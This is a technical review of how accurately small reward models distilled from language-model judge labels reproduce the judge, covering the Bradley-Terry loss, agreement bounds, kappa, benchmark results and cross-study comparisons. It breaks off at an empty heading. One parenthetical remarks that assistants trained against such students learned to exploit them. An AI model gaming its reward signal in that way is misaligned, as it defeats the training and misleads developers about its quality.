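# How closely reward models distilled from language-model judge labels reproduce the judge's accuracy

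## What is compressed when a judge becomes a reward model, and how is the loss measured?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers of chat assistants use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training in which the assistant writes answers and is adjusted towards the kind that score well. In the original method, people compare pairs of answers and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and large language models are decent substitutes. Given a prompt, two answers and an instruction to pick the better one, they often pick the answer that people pick.

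A judge is a language model that evaluates an assistant's answers, and its student is a smaller model trained on the judge's verdicts. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Developers distil because reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the assistant writes, and a strong judge is slow and costs money on every call, as Zhou, Huang and colleagues note in *RM-Distiller* (2026). A small student produces each score in a single pass.

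### From a comparison to a score

One or more language models answer each prompt in a collection, and two of the answers form a pair. In the standard recipe that Zhou and colleagues use as a baseline, the prompts come from a sample of 10,000 items in an existing preference collection, and the answers come from four open chat models of different families. The recipe draws two answers per prompt at random. The judge (GPT-4o in one run, the open model Qwen3-14B in another) picks the better one, and a three-billion-parameter student, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, is trained on these choices.

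In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) extracted the verdict differently, as probabilities. For summaries of Reddit posts, they had their judge, Google's PaLM 2 L, first write out its reasons. They then included those reasons in a second prompt that called for "1" or "2", and recorded the probability the model gave each answer. These probabilities are soft labels, whereas a bare verdict is a hard label. The judge labels the data only once, before reinforcement learning begins, so Lee and colleagues argue that even a very large judge need not be prohibitively expensive.

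To build the student, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that has a single output. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe a simple version in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. The network turns the prompt and answer into a list of features (4,096 numbers in the case of Mistral 7B), and the new layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. The sum is a single number, the scalar reward for that answer.

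Training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Let d be the student's score for the answer that the judge preferred, minus its score for the other answer. The model treats d as the log-odds that the preferred answer wins, which makes the probability of a win σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). The loss for one pair is then:

loss = −log σ(d)

If the student scores both answers equally, d is 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. The gradient of a pair's loss with respect to d has magnitude 1 − σ(d), so pairs that the student already ranks firmly in the judge's order hardly affect training, and pairs that it ranks the other way affect it most. This holds whether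 or not the judge was right, because the loss is computed the same way for correct and mistaken verdicts.

The loss depends only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every answer's score doesn't change the loss, so a reward of 4.5 is meaningful only when compared with the reward for another answer to that prompt.

Quite a lot disappears along the way. The judge reads both answers side by side and can check one against the other, but the student meets each answer alone. The judge may also write several hundred words of reasoning before it decides, and the student has to reach its score without writing anything. There is a structural limit as well. A judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or change its verdict when the two answers swap places. No assignment of one fixed number to each answer can reproduce either pattern, so some of the judge's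 behaviour is out of reach for any scalar student, whatever its size. (Some of that behaviour is error, and losing it does no harm.)

The labels also carry little information about the judge. A hard label carries at most one bit, so 10,000 labelled pairs provide at most 10,000 bits, or about 1.25 kilobytes. Soft labels and score margins carry more. Even so, most of the student's ability to recognise a bug or a false statement must come from its pretraining, and the labels mainly teach it which recognisable features should affect the reward.

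### Accuracy, agreement and the formula that links them

Three quantities describe how well the transfer went, each a share of the same set of test pairs. Two of them require a reference label for each pair, which comes from people or from the makers of a benchmark.

- Judge accuracy, a, is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer that the reference label marks as better. Lee and colleagues call it "AI labeler alignment".
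- Student accuracy, s, is the share on which the student gives that same answer the higher score.
- Agreement, f, is the share on which judge and student pick the same answer, right or wrong. It needs no reference label at all, only a second set of verdicts from the judge on pairs outside the training data.

With two answers per pair and no ties, every test pair falls into one of four groups. Let x be the share on which the two models agree and the judge is right. The other three shares follow by subtraction:

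| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge right | x | a − x | a |
| Judge wrong | 1 − a − f + x | f − x | 1 − a |

The lower right cell is f − x because two models that are both wrong about a pair must have picked the same answer. Adding up the column in which the student is right gives

s = 2x + 1 − a − f

The share x cannot exceed a or f, and it cannot fall below a + f − 1 or below zero. Putting those limits into the formula gives the range of possible student accuracies:

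|a + f − 1| ≤ s ≤ 1 − |a − f|

A judge that is right on 80% of 1,000 pairs gets 800 right, and a student that agrees with the judge on 90% of them disagrees on 100. The student gets 700 right if the judge was right on all 100 of those pairs, and 900 if the judge was wrong on all of them. So 90% agreement is compatible with a student accuracy anywhere from 70%, ten points below the judge, to 90%, ten points above it.

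In a middle case, the student's departures are unrelated to the judge's errors. Then 80 of the 100 departures turn a correct verdict into a wrong one and 20 do the reverse, so x is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 and s is 0.74. Random departures therefore lower accuracy whenever the judge is right more than half the time, and they lower it more when the judge is more accurate. To be more accurate than the judge, a student must make more than half of its departures on pairs the judge got wrong, even though those are only a fifth of all pairs.

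The formula also works in reverse, bounding agreement from the two accuracies. This use matters more for reading published results, which tend to report accuracy but not agreement. If the judge and student both score 80%, they may agree on anywhere from 60% to 100% of pairs, so equal accuracy does not show that they give the same verdicts.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) drew this distinction for image classifiers, using "fidelity" for the match to the teacher and "generalization" for accuracy on new data. In one experiment, the student network had the same design as its teacher, so it had enough capacity to copy the teacher perfectly. With a small set of training images, the student was more accurate than its teacher. Adding images raised agreement but lowered accuracy. When the teacher was instead a group of three networks, and so better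 than any single student, agreement and accuracy rose together, though a clear gap remained. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the two for distilled language models on reasoning tasks. Neither paper studies reward models, so their numbers do not carry over, but fidelity and accuracy still need to be measured separately.

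Stanton and colleagues also point out that agreement can mislead. Suppose three classifiers, trained separately, have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of cases, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%. Judged by agreement alone, the middle model looks like the better copy of the strongest, although neither was trained to copy it. Their control is to train a second student in the same way from an independent teacher and check whether it matches the first teacher just as often. If it does, the agreement comes from general competence. For reward models, the equivalent control would be a student of the same size trained on another judge's labels for the same pairs.

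The formula holds only if a, f and s are measured on the same pairs. Lee and colleagues measured judge accuracy on a sample of the training data and student accuracy on a separate held-out set. For summaries, they restricted the judge's sample to comparisons where the human annotators were confident. Subtracting one accuracy from the other therefore mixes the effect of distillation with a difference in difficulty between the two sets.

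### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models agree often even if neither has learned anything from the other. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), which tests whether people and image classifiers make the same mistakes, shows how to calculate the agreement to expect. If a judge with accuracy a and a student with accuracy s make errors independently, both are right on a × s of the cases and both are wrong on (1 − a) × (1 − s), and the expected agreement e is the sum of the two. For two observers with 95% accuracy, e is 90.5%, which *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses to explain why raw overlap is the wrong measure of shared errors. So 90% agreement between judge and student on an easy test set is not evidence of copying.

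Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest amount that was available:

κ = (f − e) / (1 − e)

A kappa of 0 means the two models agree as often as independent models would, 1 means they always agree, and a negative value means they agree less often than chance would produce. The table applies the correction to the example above, in which the judge is 80% accurate and the student disagrees with it on 100 of 1,000 pairs.

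| Departures on correct verdicts | Departures on wrong verdicts | Student accuracy | Expected agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

All four students reproduce the judge's verdict equally often, but kappa is highest for the least accurate one. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) warns that kappa's correction removes only part of the influence of accuracy. For two perfect models, kappa is undefined because there are no errors to compare.

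Geirhos and colleagues compute kappa from records of right and wrong verdicts, but it can also be computed from the verdicts themselves, "first answer" or "second answer". If the order of the answers is random and each model picks each position half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 2f − 1, or 0.80 for every student in the table. This version seems better for measuring how faithfully a student copies its judge, since it doesn't depend on which verdicts were correct. The version based on correctness is the one for testing whether the student has inherited the judge's particular mistakes.

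Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two raters, missing data and ratings on a scale, where a 3 against a 4 should count as a smaller disagreement than a 3 against a 9. This makes it useful when a judge gives marks out of ten, or when several judges label overlapping sets of pairs. For two models with complete binary verdicts, alpha is close to kappa if both models choose each position about equally often.

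None of these statistics can separate the student's errors in copying the judge from inconsistency in the judge's own labels. Lee and colleagues showed PaLM 2 L each pair twice, with the answers in opposite order, and on 18% of pairs it preferred a different answer the second time because it chose the same position. If a test compares the student with a single run of that judge, with the answers in random order, even an ideal student would match only about half of the labels on those pairs, because it never sees the order. Its overall agreement would therefore be limited to about 91%. Averaging the judge's output over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did for their labels, removes this source of noise.

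Random sampling of the judge's text has a similar effect, though the ceiling on the student's agreement with the judge is higher than the judge's agreement with itself. If a judge gives its usual verdict with probability 0.9 on every pair, two runs match on 82% of pairs, but a student that always gives the usual verdict matches a single run on 90%. Agreement of 88% would be close to the best possible with that judge, but mediocre with a judge whose verdicts never change between runs. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without the judge's repeatability.

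### What RewardBench and RM-Bench contain

Most published comparisons take their reference labels from two public benchmarks. One is *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which contains 2,985 pairs of answers in four sections. Chat (358 pairs) mostly pairs an answer from a strong model with one from a clearly weaker model. Chat Hard (456) contains answers of similar quality, along with trick cases in which the worse answer reads well but responds to a slightly different request. In Safety (740), the preferred answer refuses a dangerous or offensive prompt, or answers a harmless one that contains alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct mathematics and code with flawed versions, which in the code subsets may differ by only one or two tokens.

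The student scores each answer separately and is correct on a pair if it gives the better answer the higher score, so guessing yields 50%. Overall averages from different papers aren't always comparable, because Lambert and colleagues include a fifth section of older preference test sets, at half weight, whereas Zhou and colleagues report only the four main sections. For ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the top open model in the original results, the official score is 89.0 and the plain average of the four sections is 90.8. This 1.8-point difference is as large as some of the distillation losses researchers try to measure.

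The older test sets also have noisy labels. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy for validation sets of this kind at 60 to 70%, because human annotators disagree with one another. This noise shrinks the measured gap between judge and student. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect model scores 70%, and a true gap of ten points is measured as four. Label noise doesn't affect agreement between the two models, which is a good reason to report agreement alongside accuracy.

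Easy pairs can also hide differences between models. Many reward models score around 97% on the Chat section, and two models at that level must agree on at least 94% of pairs, even if they are unrelated. Chat Hard leaves more room for disagreement, but it has only 456 pairs, so at 70% accuracy a 95% confidence interval extends about four points either way. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) responded to rising scores with a harder benchmark built on new human prompts. Models score about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original.

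*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different weakness. When the better answer comes from a stronger model, a reward model can succeed by recognising that model's style. Here both answers usually come from GPT-4o, and the worse one contains an error that the researchers either induced or found by repeated sampling. For dangerous prompts, the harmful answer comes from an uncensored Llama model. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts: 529 in mathematics, 441 in safety, 228 in code and 129 in chat.

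Each answer exists in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Three versions of the better answer against three versions of the worse one make nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three conditions:

- Easy: the better answer has the more elaborate style, so style points towards the right choice.
- Normal: both answers have the same style.
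- Hard: the worse answer has the more elaborate style, so style points towards the wrong choice.

A model that scored responses only on style would get 100% on easy, about 50% on normal and 0% on hard, for an average of 50%. Real reward models fall somewhere between that and ignoring style. When the benchmark came out, the model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy, 74.7% on normal and 46.6% on hard. In an example from Liu and colleagues, another reward model gave a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Wrongly replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" lowered the score only to 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong sentence raised it to 4.66.

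For most students, both benchmarks are out-of-domain, meaning the test pairs come from a different source than the training pairs. In-domain accuracy, measured on pairs held back from the training collection, shows only whether the student learned its task at all. The benchmarks supply reference labels but not judge verdicts, so their scores give a and s but only place f within the bounds above. Finding f exactly requires the individual verdicts. Lambert and colleagues released the scores that the models in their study gave to each answer, which is enough to compute agreement for any judge and student that are both in the release.

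## How much accuracy is lost when a judge is compared with its own student?

Published estimates of the accuracy loss range from about one to about twelve percentage points, with the smallest from tests against human preferences and the largest from public benchmarks. Other studies use no outside reference labels and instead measure how often the student agrees with the judge, reporting agreement as high as 95%. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the studies use different measures, test pairs, students and amounts of training data.

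### Accuracy against human labels

Lee and colleagues made the oldest of these comparisons. Their judge, PaLM 2 L, labelled three datasets of pairs that people had already compared. One contains 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. The other two each contain over 40,000 pairs of assistant replies, one compared for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. They started the students from PaLM 2 XS, the extra-small model of the same family, and trained them for two or three passes through the judge's soft labels. They also trained students of the same size on the original human labels.

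| Task | Judge | Student, judge's labels | Student, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Helpfulness | 69.1% | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% | 72.1% |

The students were less accurate than the judge by 3.8 points on summaries, 1.3 on helpfulness and 2.4 on harmlessness. These gaps may not be due to distillation alone, because the judge and the students were tested on different pairs, and the judge's test sets had only 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task.

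For summaries, the researchers measured the judge's accuracy only on confidently rated pairs, which raises it and makes the loss look bigger. Annotators in this dataset agree with one another only 73 to 77% of the time, which suggests that it contains many close calls. Removing them could plausibly account for the whole 3.8-point loss. The judge's figures are also the best of ten or eleven prompts tried on the same pairs, which inflates them a little more.

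The dialogue sets had no confidence filter, so they give a cleaner comparison of judge and student, but they are small, probably with about 1,300 held-out pairs each (two thirds of a 2,000-pair test split). At that size, the 95% interval on the difference between judge and student is about three points either way, so the dialogue results are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of four or five points. Two other summary students in the same study scored above the judges that labelled their data, which is another reason to give little weight to a gap of this size.

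When trained on human labels, PaLM 2 XS reached 76.0% accuracy on helpfulness, well above the judge's 69.1%. So the judge's labels, rather than the student's small size, limited the distilled version to 67.8%. Lee and colleagues point out that the human-labelled students have a natural advantage because their training labels come from the same distribution as the test labels. These students can learn the annotators' particular tastes, which a short prompt doesn't convey to the judge.

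On summaries, the distilled student and the student trained on human labels also started from different checkpoints. The distilled student's checkpoint, a version of PaLM 2 XS already tuned to write summaries, helped it. When both started from the ordinary PaLM 2 XS, the distilled student scored 73.0% and the student trained on human labels scored 79.3%.

*SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study from LinkedIn, compares a judge with its student on a single set of examples. The judge, built on OpenAI's reasoning model o3, follows a written policy to grade from 0 to 4 how well a job posting or a member's profile fits a search. The student has eight billion parameters, was trained on 312,000 of the judge's grades, and writes its grade as text. Grading search results is a fairly different task from comparing chat answers, but the study is unusual in reporting all three relevant measures of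 agreement: judge with people, student with people, and student with judge. Each is given as linearly weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that counts a near miss on the scale as partial agreement.

| Pair of raters | Job search | People search |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and expert | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Judge and experts | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Student and experts | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Student and judge | not reported | 0.81 |

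The student lost 0.04 in both products and costs 92 times less to run than the judge. Some of that loss may be an artefact, because the LinkedIn team had taken two steps that favour the judge. It had refined the judge's policy on this same set of a few hundred examples, and had corrected some of the human labels after finding that they differed from the judge's.

The kappa of 0.81 in the last row of the table leaves plenty of disagreement between student and judge, yet the student matched the experts almost as well as the judge did (0.73 against 0.77). If the student's departures from the judge were unrelated to the judge's errors, the kappas would multiply for two-way verdicts with balanced labels, and the student's kappa with the experts would be 0.77 × 0.81, or 0.62. That rule is only a rough guide for a five-point scale, but 0.73 is far enough above 0.62 to suggest that many of the departures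 fell on examples where the judge and the experts differed. Le and colleagues describe the judge's agreement with people as the upper bound for the student, which is a sensible expectation, though a student could in principle exceed it.

### Accuracy on public benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues found much larger losses when they tested judges and students on the same public benchmarks. These losses are for students trained with the paper's baseline recipe, which fits a Bradley-Terry model to hard labels.

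The 10,000 prompts come from the Skywork preference collection, and the answers come from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Vicuna 7B. The judge scored each answer in a pair from 1 to 10 and was told not to explain its scores. The 3B student was then trained for one pass over the resulting pairs in batches of 16, or about 625 updates. The student is small and the training run short by the standards of reward modelling.

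| Test set | GPT-4o | Its student | Qwen3-14B | Its student | Untrained 3B model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 82.4 | 70.3 | 83.9 | 71.8 | 57.3 |
| RM-Bench | 67.6 | 55.9 | 69.1 | 56.7 | 51.1 |

On RewardBench, each student was 12.1 points less accurate than its own judge. On RM-Bench, the losses were 11.7 and 12.4 points. Qwen3-14B was 1.5 points more accurate than GPT-4o on both benchmarks, and its student was also more accurate than GPT-4o's on both, though differences this small might disappear if the students were retrained.

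The last column allows a different reading. It gives the accuracy of the same 3B model before any training, when prompted to act as a judge. If b is that starting accuracy, a the judge's accuracy and s the student's, then the share of the gap that training closed is

(s − b) / (a − b)

On RewardBench, training on the judge's labels closed about half of the accuracy gap between the small model and the judge. The share was 52% for GPT-4o, or (70.3 − 57.3) / (82.4 − 57.3), and 55% for Qwen3-14B. On RM-Bench, where the wrong answer often has the more polished style, the shares were only 29% and 31%. The same calculation for Lee and colleagues' summaries gives 75%, since PaLM 2 XS scored 62.7% as a judge, its distilled version 74.2% and the large judge 78.0%. However, the scores behind that 75% come from mismatched test sets.

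How much of the gap training closed depends on the starting point, and a prompted model's accuracy varies a lot with the prompt. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.6% on RewardBench when it had to name the better answer immediately, and 75.2% when it could reason first and the researchers took a majority vote over 32 attempts. If reasoning improved the 3B model by a similar amount, training on the labels would have closed rather less than half of the gap. However, a scalar reward model starts at chance, not at the prompted model's 57.3%, because its output layer is new. Measured from 50%, training closed 63% of the gap to GPT-4o on RewardBench and 34% on RM-Bench.

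Most of the 12-point gap between GPT-4o and its student on RewardBench seems to come from the student's size, the number of training pairs (10,000) or the training recipe, rather than from GPT-4o's labels. Zhou and colleagues trained the same 3B model with the same loss function on answer pairs and preference labels that came with the Skywork collection. That student scored 73.8, only 3.5 points above the one trained on GPT-4o's labels and still well below GPT-4o.

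On RM-Bench, however, the student trained on the original Skywork pairs scored 63.1, 7.2 points above GPT-4o's student. Both the answers and the labels differed between the two students' training sets, so the control can't separate their effects. A likely explanation is that the Skywork pairs depend less on style than random pairs from four chat models of uneven quality.

Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the student agrees with the judge, but the two models' benchmark accuracies limit the possible range. GPT-4o, the judge, scores 82.4% on RewardBench and the student scores 70.3%, so they must disagree on at least 12.1% of the benchmark and could disagree on as much as 47%. If the student were equally likely to depart from GPT-4o's judgment whether that judgment was right or wrong, the two would agree on about 81%.

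The same two students were also tested on IFBench and EvalBiasBench, and the results show that a single figure for accuracy loss is not very reliable. IFBench tests whether an evaluator detects answers that break a constraint in the instruction. EvalBiasBench contains pairs of answers designed to exploit known weaknesses of evaluators, such as a preference for longer answers.

| Test set | GPT-4o | Its student | Qwen3-14B | Its student | Untrained 3B model as judge |
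|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 50.8 | 50.2 | 54.2 | 52.5 | 36.9 |
| EvalBiasBench | 70.0 | 30.0 | 75.0 | 47.5 | 44.4 |

GPT-4o's student lost very different amounts of accuracy on different test sets. On IFBench it lost only 0.6 points, but GPT-4o itself scored barely above guessing, so there was almost no accuracy to lose. On EvalBiasBench the student lost 40 points. Training on GPT-4o's labels had made it less accurate than the untrained model, presumably because longer and more detailed answers won most of the comparisons in its training data.

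### Agreement with the judge itself

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, measured students' agreement with their judge directly. The judge, an open-weight reasoning model called gpt-oss-120b, supplies both the training labels and the test labels. Its accuracy is therefore 100% by definition, and a student's accuracy is its rate of agreement with the judge.

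The answer pairs come from the Tulu 3 preference mixture, a broad public collection of instructions with two candidate answers each. The researchers kept only pairs whose answers came from a pool of different language models. They ran the judge, gpt-oss-120b, at its highest reasoning effort and at temperature zero, which removes most of the random variation between runs. They trained two kinds of student from Qwen3-8B. One reads both answers and immediately names the better one, while the other writes out its reasoning first. They trained the second kind to imitate the judge's reasoning text, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the judge's verdict, 0 for the opposite verdict and −1 for an unreadable one.

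| Qwen3-8B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without reasoning | 79.8% | 90.0% |
| Reasons before answering | 85.0% | 94.8% |

Training cut the non-reasoning student's disagreements with the judge by about half, from 202 to 100 out of 1,000 pairs. It cut the reasoning student's by about two thirds, from 150 to 52. Most of the agreement was present before training, as one would expect of two competent models from different developers.

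Both students see the two answers together and output a verdict as text, with no scalar head, so neither is a reward model in the usual sense. They can therefore copy the judge's circular preferences or its bias towards the first answer, which a scalar student cannot do. Such copying counts as agreement on this test.

A scalar reward model can't write anything before it scores, so the other student's 90.0% is a better guide here than the reasoning student's result. Even that figure may be too high. The test set in the main experiments of Liu and colleagues had 738 examples, and if the pairwise test was about as large, the sampling error is roughly two points either way.

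The main experiments themselves come closer to reward modelling. In these, the judge and the students looked at one answer at a time and gave it a mark from 0 to 9. A 14-billion-parameter student that doesn't reason reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 with the judge, up from 0.42 before training. This student has to work without seeing the competing answer, just as a scalar model does, and it still tracked the judge's marks closely. An alpha of 0.88 doesn't mean 88% of pairs, though. Two answers with the same whole-number mark would be a tie, and alpha rewards a student for telling terrible answers from excellent ones, which is easier than ranking two good ones. (High agreement on this test did not stop the assistants trained against such students from learning to exploit them.)

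Other students have done much worse on pairs from their own training source. Mahan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B students on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4. The students matched GPT-4's label on only 73 to 74% of held-out pairs from the same set. They were as large as Liu and colleagues' students and the test was equally in-domain, so the difference must come from the labels or the pairs. Perhaps many of the UltraFeedback pairs are close calls, or GPT-4's verdicts on them would change from one run to the next. Either would limit how often a student could match GPT-4's labels.

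*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) includes a rare measurement of such a ceiling. JudgeLM-7B, a text-writing student of GPT-4, scored 82.4% on its own test set, where the reference labels are GPT-4's. A GPT-4 version from November 2023 scored 84.2% on the same test. The student was therefore only 1.8 points worse than that version at reproducing GPT-4's labels, although comparing it with a perfect score would suggest a loss of nearly 18 points.

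### Why the losses differ

| Study | Student | Judge-labelled training data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 XS, scalar | 40,000 to 92,000 pairs, soft labels | Human labels, in-domain | 1.3 to 3.8 points lost |
| Zhou and colleagues | 3B, scalar | 10,000 prompts, hard labels | RewardBench, out-of-domain | 12.1 points lost |
| Liu and colleagues | 8B, text verdict | Drawn from 100,000 pairs | Judge's labels, in-domain | 90.0 to 94.8% agreement |
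| Mahan and colleagues | 8B, scalar and text | 61,000 pairs | Judge's labels, in-domain | 73 to 74% agreement |
| Le and colleagues | 8B, text grade | 312,000 gradings | Expert grades, in-domain | Kappa lower by 0.04 |

**The yardstick.** Part of the spread is arithmetic. If a student agrees with its judge on a share f of pairs and departs from it at random on the rest, the net loss of accuracy is

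a − s = (1 − f)(2a − 1)

With agreement fixed at 90%, the loss depends only on how accurate the judge appears on the test:

| Judge accuracy on the test | Expected loss at 90% agreement |
|---|---|
| 69.1% (Lee and colleagues, helpfulness) | 3.8 points |
| 78.0% (Lee and colleagues, summaries) | 5.6 points |
| 82.4% (GPT-4o on RewardBench) | 6.5 points |
| 100% (the judge's own labels) | 10.0 points |

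The same quality of copying can therefore appear as a loss of either four points or ten. Noisy human labels lower the judge's measured accuracy, which is one reason the losses Lee and colleagues report look so small.

By the same arithmetic, a student model that agreed with GPT-4o on 90% of pairs should lose 6.5 points on RewardBench, but Zhou and colleagues' student lost 12.1. Either it agreed with GPT-4o less often than that, or its disagreements fell mainly on pairs that GPT-4o had judged correctly.

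The source of the test pairs probably has the largest effect on how much accuracy is lost. JudgeLM shows this most clearly because the same student was tested on both in-domain and out-of-domain pairs. It scored 1.8 points below GPT-4 on its own test set and 18.2 points below on MT-Bench (48.7% against 66.9%), a set of multi-turn conversations. JudgeLM had learned only from single-turn examples. The reference labels also differed between the two tests, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold increase in the gap.

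Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a general language model into a classifier for one task, overfitted to its training data. Their evidence comes from three students of different designs, all trained on JudgeLM's data. They compared the students' predictions with one another's and with GPT-4's, using an F1 score, a measure of overlap that balances false positives and false negatives. The score was 83 to 85 between any two students but only 64 to 65 between a student and GPT-4, so the students had learned something in common from the labels that differed somewhat from GPT-4's way of judging.

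Zhou and colleagues tested their student models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which are out-of-domain for those models. The 12-point loss they found falls between JudgeLM's two figures. The other studies in the table tested their students on pairs from the same source as the training data, which is easier but less realistic for reinforcement learning, where the assistant's answers keep changing as it trains.

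**The type of student.** On in-domain tests, there is little sign that a model that reads both answers and replies in words copies a judge better than one that gives each answer a number, as long as neither student reasons. Mahan and colleagues trained the same 8B model both ways, and the text version and the Bradley-Terry version, which scores each answer, had comparable accuracies on UltraFeedback. Huang and colleagues gave a 7B model either its usual text output or a new classification layer, and the two scored 82.4% and 82.2% on JudgeLM's test. The model with the classification layer still saw both answers, so this experiment tests the output format rather than scalar scoring. An encoder model one-twentieth the size scored 81.3%.

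Given these results, it is reasonable to expect a scalar student of similar size to reach about the 90.0% agreement that Liu and colleagues found, with some allowance for verdicts that depend on the order of the answers. The results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar pairs. Mahan and colleagues report that their generative students, particularly those that reason, did much better than Bradley-Terry models out-of-domain, so a scalar student may lose more accuracy there. Reasoning separately added almost five points of agreement in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

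Training details also matter within one type of student. The LinkedIn student's kappa with human experts for people search rose from 0.54 to 0.735 over a series of revisions, in which the team added examples of rare grades, updated all of the model's weights instead of a small set of added ones, and improved the judge. Evaluating the first version would have shown a loss several times larger than the final 0.04.

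Having too few labels may explain some of the loss. The study with the fewest labels, 10,000, has the largest loss in the table, while the LinkedIn student had thirty times as many and a small loss. Zhou and colleagues' students also got worse when trained on fewer prompts. But the number of labels can't explain all of the loss, since the UltraFeedback students reached only 74% agreement after training on 61,000 pairs. The 10,000-label study also used hard labels, a 3B student and out-of-domain tests, any of which could have widened its gap.

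A direct test would train a scalar student of about eight billion parameters on 100,000 verdicts from one judge, then score both models on held-out pairs from the same source and on a benchmark, and report how often they agree on each. None of the studies in the table does this. Based on the parts they do cover, a reasonable guess is that the student would agree with the judge on about 90% of familiar pairs when the judge's verdicts are stable. If the disagreements were random and the judge were 80 to 85% accurate, the student would be about six or seven points less accurate than the judge. On unfamiliar pairs, the loss could easily be twice that.

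## How well do open reward models trained on GPT-4 labels match GPT-4?

Several of the popular reward models that developers could download in 2023 and 2024 were trained on GPT-4 labels. The best of these, Starling-RM-34B, scored about three points below a 2024 version of GPT-4 on RewardBench, while those with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored roughly 10 to 18 points below it. Published results for these models include accuracy but not agreement with GPT-4. Two smaller research projects did measure agreement. In one of them, reward models matched GPT-4's labels on 90 to 97% of pairs from the same source as their training data, but did little better than guessing on RewardBench.

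### Where the labels came from

UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model from 2023, was trained partly on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. (The 61,000-pair version that Mahan and colleagues used keeps two answers per prompt.) UltraRM's developers also used human comparisons, which according to Lambert and colleagues came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and OpenAI's summary comparisons. UltraRM's score is therefore a poor measure of distillation, because it reflects human labels as well as GPT-4's.

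*UltraFeedback* (2023) partly separates the effect of GPT-4's labels from that of human comparisons, because its developers also trained a version of their reward model, UltraRM, on GPT-4's labels alone. Averaged over several tests of human preference, that version beat the open reward models of the time by more than 6.3 points. Adding the human comparisons brought another 3.1 points when the developers used GPT-4's overall marks, and 4.2 when they used its marks for separate qualities. Some of this extra gain probably came from familiarity with the test sets, since the developers single out only WebGPT as a fair test of generalisation, one that neither they nor most of their rivals had trained on. The results compare UltraRM only with other reward models, so they don't show how close it came to GPT-4.

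The two Starling reward models, with 7 and 34 billion parameters, come closer to being trained on GPT-4 labels alone. Lambert and colleagues note that Starling's developers did not use the human datasets that went into UltraRM. Starling's preference data, Nectar, contains about 183,000 prompts, each with seven answers that GPT-4 ranked from best to worst. Each ranking yields 21 pairs, so Nectar amounts to about 3.8 million comparisons, although the 21 from one prompt are far from independent.

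The Allen Institute for AI, which made the Tulu 3 preference mixture mentioned in the last section, released earlier Tulu models that learned from the same two GPT-4 collections. Tulu 2.5 includes ordinary scalar reward models, some trained on UltraFeedback and one on a 60,000-pair sample of Nectar. The Tulu 2 models are chat assistants tuned on UltraFeedback with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A DPO model can still score an answer y to a prompt x, by comparing how likely it is to write that answer with how likely its untuned predecessor was:

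score = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the tuned model's probability, π_ref is the predecessor's and β is a constant. The full formula has another term, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when we subtract one answer's score from the other's. Like a scalar reward model, a DPO model therefore scores each answer without taking the other as input.

### Scores beside GPT-4 on RewardBench

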